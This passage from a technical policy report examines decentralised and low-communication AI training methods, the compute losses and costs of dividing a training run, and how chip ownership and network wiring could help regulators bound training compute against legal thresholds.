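Sparsification goes further by sending only the largest numbers in the update. Used alone, it would repeatedly throw away small changes that point the same way and add up to something important. Error feedback solves most of this problem. Each replica keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next update. Covenant-72B, an open training run described below, used a method called SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, write in this form:

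sent = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

e_new = β × e + Δ − sent

Here, e is the leftover from earlier rounds, Top-k keeps the k largest numbers, Q rounds them to a few bits, and β is 0.95, so old leftovers gradually shrink.

Suppose an update has three numbers, 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10, and the replica may send only one. It sends 0.50 and keeps the other two. If the next update is 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, the replica adds 95% of the leftovers and gets 0.10, 0.44 and −0.045. It now sends 0.44, out of the 0.45 that the second weight has built up over two rounds, so the change it held back arrives late but is not lost. Covenant-72B got good results with two-bit numbers even though two bits had failed in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests.

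### The traffic for a 72-billion-parameter model

The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed its updates with SparseLoCo. This method divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends 64 from each block. Each number sent takes two bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much.

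This is the compression of "more than 146×" that Lidin and colleagues report, and it fits only if the uncompressed numbers have 32 bits. Against 16-bit numbers, which the Decoupled DiLoCo tests used as their baseline, the factor would be 73. The table shows what one participant has to upload each time the replicas exchange updates:

| Form of the update | Size | Upload time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
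| 32-bit numbers | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| 16-bit numbers | 144 GB | 3.2 hours |
| 4-bit numbers | 36 GB | 48 minutes |
| SparseLoCo | about 2 GB | about 160 seconds |

The 146-fold figure covers a single exchange. Covenant-72B's replicas took 30 steps between exchanges, so they uploaded about 4,400 times less data than data-parallel training in 32-bit numbers would have required. That total is the one to compare with the 400-fold reduction Jaghouar and colleagues advertised for their model, INTELLECT-1, which already combines a factor of 4 from 8-bit numbers with a factor of 100 from exchanging updates every 100 steps.

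Participants download more data than they upload. In Covenant-72B, each participant stored its update online, and all the others downloaded it. With 20 participants, each had to download 19 updates of about 2 GB, or 37 GB in total. The download grows with the number of participants. With about 146 of them, it would be as large as a single uncompressed update, unless someone merged the updates first.

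This makes one of the run's best-known results hard to explain. Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. But at the reported limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, the upload would take 143 seconds and the download about ten minutes, and participants would be computing only about two thirds of the time. The reported time would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. Participants would then have had connections of several gigabits a second, far faster than most homes have. The result still shows that ordinary internet infrastructure can carry such a run, but it is weak evidence that household connections could.

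### Why dividing the layers is harder

All these methods put a full copy of the model at every site, so each site needs enough memory to hold it. A developer with smaller sites could instead split the model's stack of layers between them, which is called pipeline parallelism. One site holds the lower layers and sends its results for each token, called activations, to the site holding the upper layers. After the prediction, that site sends gradients back.

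A site with a full replica of the model can train for 20 minutes without exchanging data with other sites. If the model is divided between sites, the site with the upper layers can't begin a step until it receives activations from the site with the lower layers, which can't finish the step until it receives gradients back. So DiLoCo's main saving, exchanging data less often, is not available between the parts of a divided model.

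Suppose one Covenant-72B participant had split its replica of the model in half between two sites. The model represents each token by 8,192 numbers between layers, and a participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each step. At two bytes per number, the first site would send 6.4 GB of activations and receive 6.4 GB of gradients per step. Each step lasted about 40 seconds, so the link would need to carry 1.3 gigabits a second in each direction. Over the 30 steps of a round, it would carry 193 GB each way, compared with the 2 GB that a participant with a whole replica uploads.

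Larger models are less affected by this. Epoch AI explains that the traffic between a model's layers grows in proportion to their width, while the computation done between transfers grows with the square of the width. Activations can also be compressed. The company Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with activations compressed up to a hundredfold, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model over a network of volunteers. A hundredfold reduction would bring the 193 GB down to about the size of Covenant-72B's uploads.

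Several small sites can combine the two methods by splitting one replica among themselves and exchanging DiLoCo updates with other such groups. Rahman considers this worthwhile when each site is too small to hold a model of the right size for the run, although compressing the activations wastes some of the compute.

### One developer with several sites

Epoch AI calls training "decentralized" both when a company links its own data centres and when strangers pool their chips. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, separates organisational from community-driven decentralisation. Below, "distributed training" means that one developer controls all the sites, and "decentralised training" means that independent participants contribute them.

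A company that owns its sites can avoid most of the difficulties described so far by buying bandwidth. Rahman cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which found that a developer could link 23 large data centres with 4,800 km of optical fibre and train one model with 10 gigawatts of power.

Low-communication methods would let a company do something similar without building new links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained in four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Three of the eight learners were in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than data-parallel training over the same connections.

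Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with data-parallel training "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth beforehand. The published benchmark scores, 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data-parallel training, come from separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, so they don't directly measure the 12-billion-parameter model. The run is good evidence that distance need not slow training down, but the evidence that quality holds up comes from the smaller models.

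In a distributed run, the developer knows the run total, because it controls every learner and needs to know how much training the model has had. The licence issuer's ledger can give an upper bound on that total only if the developer also owns all the chips, but DiLoCo does not require the learners to have the same owner.

### Open networks of participants

INTELLECT-1 was the first 10-billion-parameter model trained by independent participants around the world. The company Prime Intellect organised the run, which took 42 days in October and November 2024. Thirty providers lent machines with eight H100s each, and up to 14 machines ran at a time, in as many as eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. In their paper on the run, Jaghouar and colleagues thank several providers only by their online nicknames.

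Each machine trained for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, between exchanges. With machines only in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds, and the machines were computing 96% of the time. With machines on all three continents, a typical exchange took 469 seconds, and they were computing 83% of the time. Providers joined and left with little disruption, but when four of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

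The model was mediocre for its size. In tests by Jaghouar and colleagues, it scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Two of Meta's LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion.

*Covenant-72B*, published in March 2026 by Lidin and colleagues, describes what they called the largest decentralised pre-training run so far. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the run, whereas INTELLECT-1's organisers chose who could take part. The project used a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls, to coordinate participants and pay them for useful work.

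Open entry requires checking for bad or fake contributions. A program called the validator tested a sample of the updates on small amounts of text to see whether each one improved the model. It also compared each update's improvement on text assigned to that participant with its improvement on other text. A participant who had copied someone else's update would tend to do no better on its own assigned text, and the validator marked it down. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and the validator accepted 16.9, with a limit of 20.

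Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the run. The true number may be higher, because they counted identities on the blockchain, and an identity can pass from one owner to another. The blockchain publicly records which identities took part, but not the names of the companies or people behind them.

They also ran five models through the same tests. The table adds a compute figure for each model, calculated with the Commission's formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. Consilience is another decentralised model, from the company Nous Research, while K2 and Llama 2 were trained on conventional clusters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text.

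| Model | Parameters | Training | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Decentralised, selected participants | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | Decentralised, selected participants | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Decentralised, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | 65 billion | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
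| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches the two conventional models with less compute than either. But the models were trained on different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a conventional run with Covenant-72B's data might have done better. Consilience scored about the same as random guessing on MMLU, which has four answers per question, despite using nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Low-communication training can work at 72 billion parameters, but it doesn't always produce a capable model.

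The Commission's two ways of estimating compute would probably give different totals for Covenant-72B. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A count of all the chips and their hours would also include the compute spent on updates that the validator rejected, nearly a third of those submitted.

By either count the run was far below the legal thresholds. Based on the published batch sizes and timings, the accepted participants together did about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, as much as 170 H100s at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. At that pace the run would take about 81 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than four and a half years. In December 2025 Epoch AI had put the same network's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 13 times more, which is hard to reconcile with the published batch sizes and timings.

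A B200 that stayed in the Covenant-72B run from start to finish would have done about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, much the same as a chip in a frontier run. Each H100 in the earlier 30,000-chip example did 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, but that run reached 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times Covenant-72B's total.

Reinforcement learning has drawn more participants. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that an open network helped train with this method. Epoch AI estimates that the network had more than 800 machines, which mostly wrote attempts at problems and together used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

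Open networks are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier runs, but were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs at the end of 2025. It thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop this growth and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, simulates proteins and reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. An AI network of that size could pass the EU threshold in about 50 days but would need more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that open networks probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

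Run totals are easy to work out for the runs in the table because their organisers published the size of the model and the number of tokens. The same training methods would work for a few companies that each had thousands of chips and a fast connection, trained a model together, and published nothing.

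## How much compute a divided run loses, and what it costs

When groups of chips train one model and rarely exchange updates, some of their computation is wasted. The waste determines how much more a divided run costs. It also weakens the link between a run's total FLOP and the model's quality, and compute thresholds depend on that link.

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate how much compute a divided run loses. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to halt risky development of superhuman AI, under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the agreement's drafters wanted a limit that ordinary people would never break by accident but that would still prevent unregistered clusters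 from jointly training a dangerous model. Rahman asked what a well-funded developer could do in about two years with many sites just under that limit, joined by internet connections of 100 megabits a second.

### From raw compute to useful compute

The simulator starts with C_throughput, the raw number of FLOP that the chips spend on training, and reduces it twice:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

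C_local is the compute a single cluster would need to train the same model equally well. C_quality is the compute a single cluster would need to train an equally good model if its owner could also choose the best model size.

The factor η is a product of four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the penalty for synchronising rarely. If replicas take H steps between exchanges, η_H = 1 − α × log10(H), where α gets smaller as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps leaves 91% of the compute.
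- η_comp is the penalty for compressing updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the results of Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the penalty for replicas that learn different things from different data. Two replicas can each find a good solution whose average is worse than either. This is the largest loss in most of the runs Rahman modelled, where η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
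- η_act is the penalty for compressing activations when several sites divide a model's layers among them. If every site holds a whole replica, it equals 1.

The factor χ corrects for a model that is too small for its training budget. It relies on the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which gives the best balance between model size and training text for a given amount of compute, usually approximated as 20 tokens per parameter. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a run of 10^25 FLOP should train a model of about 290 billion parameters. A small site may not have enough memory for a model that size, so its owner would have to train a smaller one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining.

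### Thirty-four small sites

To do the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster, Rahman's cheapest arrangement uses 34 sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each. A GH200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The simulated run uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' rated speed, so each site can do 3.17 × 10^16 FLOP a second at best. At 40% of that speed, the average assumed in earlier sections, the 34 sites do this much over 740 days:

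34 × 3.17 × 10^16 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Each site holds a full replica of a model with 160 billion parameters and exchanges updates every 19 steps. With α at about 0.05, η_H is 0.94. Compression loses another 1%, and η_act is 1 because the sites do not divide the layers. Rahman gives the total efficiency as 0.37, which leaves about 0.40 for η_rep, so drift between the 34 replicas wastes more than half of the arithmetic.

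C_local is therefore 2.7 × 10^25 × 0.37 = 10^25 FLOP. The developer trained the model on about 28 trillion tokens, seven times the efficient amount for its size, so χ is 0.625 and C_quality is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A well-planned central run could have matched the model with less than a quarter of the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP the developer used.

The hardware costs $30.7 million. Rahman multiplies $28,000 per chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.23 to cover the rest of the cluster, and by 544 chips. The figure leaves out buildings, electricity and the staff needed to install and maintain the hardware at 34 sites.

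### What the largest runs buy

The table below shows all seven runs in Rahman's results. Four of the targets are the training compute of existing models, and three are compute thresholds. Dividing each C_local by its η gives the raw FLOP.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | η | Raw FLOP | C_local | C_quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
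| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million | 0.37 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91.3 million | 0.26 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | 0.42 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
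| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 0.39 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Small runs lose little quality when divided. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware can pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement, and train a model nearly as good as one from a single cluster. Returns on hardware spending fall sharply for larger runs. From the 10^25 row to the 10^26 row, hardware cost grows 124-fold, while C_quality grows only 3.3-fold.

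In the two largest runs, pairs of sites share a replica by dividing its layers, and the replicas exchange updates every three steps. These runs have a better η than Llama, but η leaves out the time chips spend idle. The 4,706 sites have about 75,000 H100s. At 40% of their 8-bit speed for 740 days, those chips could do 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times the raw total in the table. Presumably the chips spend most of the two years waiting for data over slow connections. In one data centre, the same chips would do 10^26 FLOP in 39 days, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

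The $3.8 billion run therefore produces a model that a well-planned central run could match with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about that much compute, though a developer using today's methods would get a better model from the same amount. The run is well above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but its model lacks the capability legislators had in mind when they set it.

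The gap is wider than Rahman's summary suggests because California's SB 53 counts all operations, whether or not they improved the model. It would count both the last run and the Llama run as 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twelve times the last run's C_quality. The Llama run would need $441 million of hardware. Rahman writes that a developer could evade SB 53 with $3.8 billion of hardware, but that is the price of matching the quality of a 10^26 FLOP run done in a single cluster. Crossing the legal threshold costs far less, but it also yields less effective compute.

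Rahman also concludes that distributed training on such hardware can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The table doesn't support this, since GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the C_quality of the most expensive run. Rahman argues that C_quality is too harsh on moderate overtraining, because developers often overtrain on purpose to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. That is a fair point about moderate overtraining, but the last run overtrains its model 51-fold.

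### How far to trust the model

Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulated runs use models at least ten times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman is confident that divided runs can cross the thresholds but much less confident about the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

Much of the evidence comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with both ordinary data-parallel training and DiLoCo, searching for the best settings for each. They then used the pattern in those settings to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The DiLoCo replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps, and every model except the smallest trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The next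 table compares DiLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small percentages correspond to much larger differences in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, so a run whose loss is 1% too high has in effect lost roughly a fifth of its compute. Training the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas would need about 25% more compute to match data-parallel training, and training the 10-billion-parameter model with four replicas would need about 6% more.

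They also fitted one formula to model size N and number of replicas M together:

L(N, M) ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count N, so DiLoCo with M replicas needs M^0.24 times as much compute as DiLoCo with one replica to reach the same loss. That is 1.6 times as much for eight replicas and 2.3 times for 34. Rahman's efficiency of 0.37 for 34 sites implies slightly more, 2.7 times. Epoch AI used the same experiments to estimate 1.5 times as much compute for eight sites and about six times for 10,000.

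The formula applies the same penalty for dividing a run whatever the model's size, but in the table the penalty shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. If it keeps shrinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would lose much less than the formula predicts. However, with four replicas the penalty rose slightly between 4 and 10 billion parameters, from 0.18% to 0.29%, so the trend may not continue.

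Larger experiments give mixed evidence. The AI newsletter *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) describes a test of DiLoCoX, a low-communication method, on a 107-billion-parameter model. The researchers used 20 machines with eight chips each and slowed the connections to 1 gigabit a second. Partway through training, the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. They called the degradation negligible, but closing a gap of nearly 8% at the end of a full run would take more than four times the compute. The gap may still close with further training, so the test is inconclusive.

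Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a success for the simulator because it matched Llama 2 70B with fewer tokens. The run provides a good deal of evidence about large models but very little about hundreds of replicas, because it had at most 20 participants per round. Llama 2 is also an easy model to match, for the reasons given earlier.

The running time matters as much as the efficiency. Rahman takes the limit from an Epoch AI formula:

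T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth in hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. If they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake one who started a long run earlier. At today's rates, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting. Rahman gets a limit of 740 days by assuming that MIRI's agreement has slowed hardware progress to 6% a year, software to 50% and investment to 3%.

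A licensing scheme without such an agreement wouldn't slow progress much. In four and a half months, the 34 sites would do about 5 × 10^24 raw FLOP, half the European threshold. A developer would need more than five times as many sites to get back to the original C_local, because efficiency falls as replicas are added. Rahman says six-month runs would still pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins, which is true of the 10^24 limit in MIRI's agreement but not of the 10^25 row.

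The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough good text. The 10^25 run uses 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. For the 10^26 run, Rahman mentions tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. But the row's figures imply about 235 trillion, since the chips do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a model with 180 billion parameters. A developer would have to repeat much of the text, and a model learns less from repeated text, so the real C_quality would probably be lower than 2.1 × 10^25.

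### A few large clusters

Most of the losses in Rahman's table come from the small size of the sites, which the developer accepts to stay unregistered. A developer whose chips are all licensed doesn't need small sites. The three companies from the first section each have 10,000 licensed H100s in one cluster. Each cluster has 800 terabytes of fast memory, enough for a model of the right size, so χ is close to 1. The run has three replicas instead of 34 or 2,353.

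Charles and colleagues' results for two and four replicas suggest that dividing the run this way takes between 0 and about 6% more compute, which would lengthen the 97-day run by at most six days. At Rahman's prices, the 30,000 chips cost about $1.5 billion, less than half as much as the 4,706 small sites. After about three months, the companies would have a model trained with the equivalent of nearly 10^26 FLOP, while the small sites would take two years to train one with a fifth of that.

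The evidence that a divided run loses so little compute comes from models of at most 10 billion parameters, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would ideally train a model about 90 times larger. Google's results also support the finding, though. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports comparable benchmark scores for eight learners and for data-parallel training, both on the dense models described earlier and on mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters.

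Dividing a very large run can even save compute, because a broken chip interrupts only its own learner, and failures become more frequent as a run grows. Google's simulation of hardware failures, described earlier, also covered 150,000 chips. Eight learners spent 98% of the time on useful work, compared with 88% for data-parallel training. That is 11% more useful work, which exceeds the compute lost by dividing the run among four replicas.

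The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, which is probably too pessimistic. Rahman cites Meta's figure of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per chip every six years. At that rate, the gain for 150,000 chips would be much smaller. Still, a company with several large clusters can expect to lose little compute by dividing a run, and regulators can't count on the loss to deter it. Missing this kind of run would also matter most, because nearly all its FLOP go into the quality of the model.

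### Forecasts and the size of frontier runs

Epoch AI's forecasts concern open networks of volunteers and small providers, which face many of the same handicaps as Rahman's small sites. If decentralised runs kept growing twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, the rates given earlier, decentralised runs would catch up after five and a half years. Epoch AI estimates, by comparison with Folding@home and the computers that secure Bitcoin, that the networks could recruit enough chips to grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer runs, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times the compute of today's decentralised runs.

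Epoch AI expects this room to last three to six years, but at twentyfold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three. Frontier runs would have grown nearly a hundredfold in that time, so the networks would still be about 20 times behind when they ran out of room. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the networks won't catch up this decade.

The largest companies can train at a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 3 × 10^20 FLOP a second of effective training work. A run there could pass the European threshold in about nine hours and the Californian one in under four days. In its comparison with decentralised runs, Epoch AI puts the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, at several times 10^26 FLOP. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest of 2026 would take more than 10^27 FLOP.

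At that size, dividing a run among a few sites doesn't bring each site's share below the thresholds. The 10-gigawatt run that Sevilla and Troynikov studied for Epoch AI would use 23 data centres because no single place could easily supply the power. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At that rate, each of the 23 sites would contribute about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirteen times the Californian threshold. A regulator could tell from any one site that the run was large enough for the rule to apply.

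A developer who wanted to keep every part of a 10^27 run below 10^26 would need more than ten separate owners, each with a cluster on the scale of 30,000 H100s. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that this makes hiding a frontier run unrealistic. It cites compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even counting all their sites together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Large data centres are hard to keep secret, and so is the construction of fibre-optic cables between them.

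The argument about ownership is strong for the frontier, and the companies' behaviour supports it. Transformer points out that they keep building giant data centres even though enough power is hard to find, which suggests that central training still has a considerable advantage. It also reports signs that they want both giant data centres and the ability to train across several sites. Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, and Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres.

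Transformer's argument about cables is weaker now. When Transformer made it, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters. Google later trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions and needed no new cables. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, but by December 2025 Epoch AI considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible.

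Transformer's reassurance also covers only the frontier, and the legal thresholds do not rise with it. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is no longer at the frontier, but both the European and the Californian rules apply to it. Three owners could divide it so that each did less than 10^26 FLOP, using about 20,000 H100s each for 97 days. At Rahman's prices, each owner's chips would cost roughly $1 billion, or less if rented. More than a dozen companies would have that much hardware, and a list of them would not show which were training a model together.

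## What the wiring between chips shows about the size of a run

The cables between chips are better evidence of joint training than a list of the chips' owners. Ordinary large-scale training needs very fast links among all the chips involved. These links are expensive, so an inspector who knows where they run can tell which chips could easily have worked on one model.

### How a large cluster is wired

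The fastest links are inside a rack, a cabinet of computers. Nvidia's recent racks hold 72 chips connected by NVLink, the company's own type of link. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model pre-trained for 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 85 racks. Within a rack, each chip had 7.2 terabits a second of bandwidth each way (1.8 terabytes a second counting both directions). Between racks, each chip had 400 gigabits a second, 18 times less.

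Other clusters have faster connections between racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives 800 gigabits a second per chip for its Fairwater sites. Nvidia says its newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists the rack's speeds as 3.6 terabytes a second per chip inside the rack, again counting both directions, and 1.6 terabits a second between racks.

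Data travels between racks through switches, machines that forward it from one cable to another. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies. Each chip's 800-gigabit connection splits into eight smaller ones, each leading to a separate network called a plane. Within a plane, a lower switch has 256 cables down to chips and 256 up to higher switches. Each higher switch connects to 512 lower ones, so two layers of switches can join 256 × 512 = 131,072 chips. The designers wanted any half of the chips to be able to exchange data with the other half at full speed, so that operators could place a job on whichever chips were free.

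Links between buildings vary most. Microsoft has built its own long-distance optical network to connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to each other and to older data centres. In Google's four-region run, described earlier, the connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

| Connection | Speed each way |
|---|---|
| Inside a Vera Rubin rack | 14.4 terabits a second per chip |
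| Inside a GB300 rack | 7.2 terabits a second per chip |
| Between Vera Rubin racks | 1.6 terabits a second per chip |
| Between racks at Fairwater | 800 gigabits a second per chip |
| Between racks in the Beam cluster | 400 gigabits a second per chip |
| Between regions in Google's run | 2 to 5 gigabits a second, shared by many chips |

### Why an ordinary run needs fast links

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a replica usually occupies many. Suppose one replica of the 72-billion-parameter model from earlier fills one rack, which must send its 288 gigabytes of gradients to the other racks at every step. If each of the rack's 72 chips has a connection of 400 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 0.08 seconds. Over a shared connection of 5 gigabits a second, it would take nearly eight minutes, and the chips would be idle for almost all of that time.

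One slow link can delay every chip, because all of them must finish a step before the next one starts. Araujo and colleagues report that a fault in one network component briefly disrupted the links of three machines in a 50,000-chip job, and the whole job ran about 25% slower for a minute.

Developers therefore spend heavily on networks. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, put the network at roughly 20% of the cost of training a frontier model. They also recorded traffic from AI jobs on up to 4,096 chips and calculated how long the same jobs would take on faster and slower networks. A job with xAI's Grok-1 would take nearly the same time over a wide range of speeds, while the time for one with Meta's Llama 70B would depend mainly on bandwidth. There is no single minimum speed below which ordinary training becomes impractical.

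### Adding up the chips that fast links join

If training needs fast links, an inspector can put a ceiling on run totals from a map of the network and an honest FLOP meter on each chip:

1. List every chip, with the FLOP it did in the period that matters.
2. Choose a minimum speed, s.
3. Draw a line between any two chips that can exchange data at speed s or faster, including through switches.
4. Start with any chip and collect all the chips that the lines lead to, directly or through other chips. These form one group. Repeat with the remaining chips until every chip belongs to a group.
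5. Add up the FLOP within each group.

When many chips share a link, as they do between buildings, the inspector has to divide the link's capacity among them. A link of 10 terabits a second shared by 12,000 chips gives each one only 0.8 gigabits a second, a thousandth of what a chip at Fairwater has inside its own site.

If every run needs links of at least speed s, then for any run,

run total ≤ sum of the FLOP done by all chips in its group.

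This resembles the ceiling from a licensee's ledger, but it doesn't depend on who owns the chips. Three companies with chips on one network would fall into the same group, even if the licence issuer had no reason to connect them.

Like the ledger, the ceiling is most useful for small groups of chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 3,000 H100s would need about 2.7 years to do 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector could rule out a run of that size on such a cluster if it had no fast links to the outside.

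### Three tenants and two buildings

The method can overstate the size of a run. Suppose a cloud company has 24,000 H100s on one network and rents 8,000 to each of three customers, who train three unrelated models for 125 days. Each model takes 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the lines join all 24,000 chips into one group, the three runs would look to an inspector like a single run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the Californian threshold.

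The method can also understate a run. Suppose a developer uses low-communication methods to train one model on the same 24,000 chips, with 12,000 in each of two buildings joined by a slow link. If s is higher than the link's speed per chip, the inspector finds two groups, each with a total of 5.1 × 10^25, which is half the compute used to train the model.

| Use of the 24,000 chips over 125 days | Groups found | Highest group total | Largest run total |
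|---|---|---|---|
| Three customers on one network, three models | 1 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Two buildings with a slow link, one model | 2 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

Choosing a different s doesn't help. The three customers' chips are connected to each other in the same way as the chips within one customer's job, so any s high enough to separate the customers also breaks each job into single servers. Lowering s until the two buildings form one group also joins any other buildings with a similar link, whether or not they are related, and at a low enough s everything with an internet connection is one group.

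Both situations resemble how companies work now. Araujo and colleagues write that small teams manage supercomputers that run several training jobs at once. The jobs they describe use about 50,000 and 75,000 chips, well below the 131,072 that their network design allows. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's connected data centres as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

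Overstating a run does less damage than understating it, because the cloud company can answer an inquiry with its rental records, whereas an understated run gives nobody a reason to inquire. Any rule that exempts small sites has the same problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres if a government is trying to evade the rules.

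### Grouping chips by the traffic they exchange

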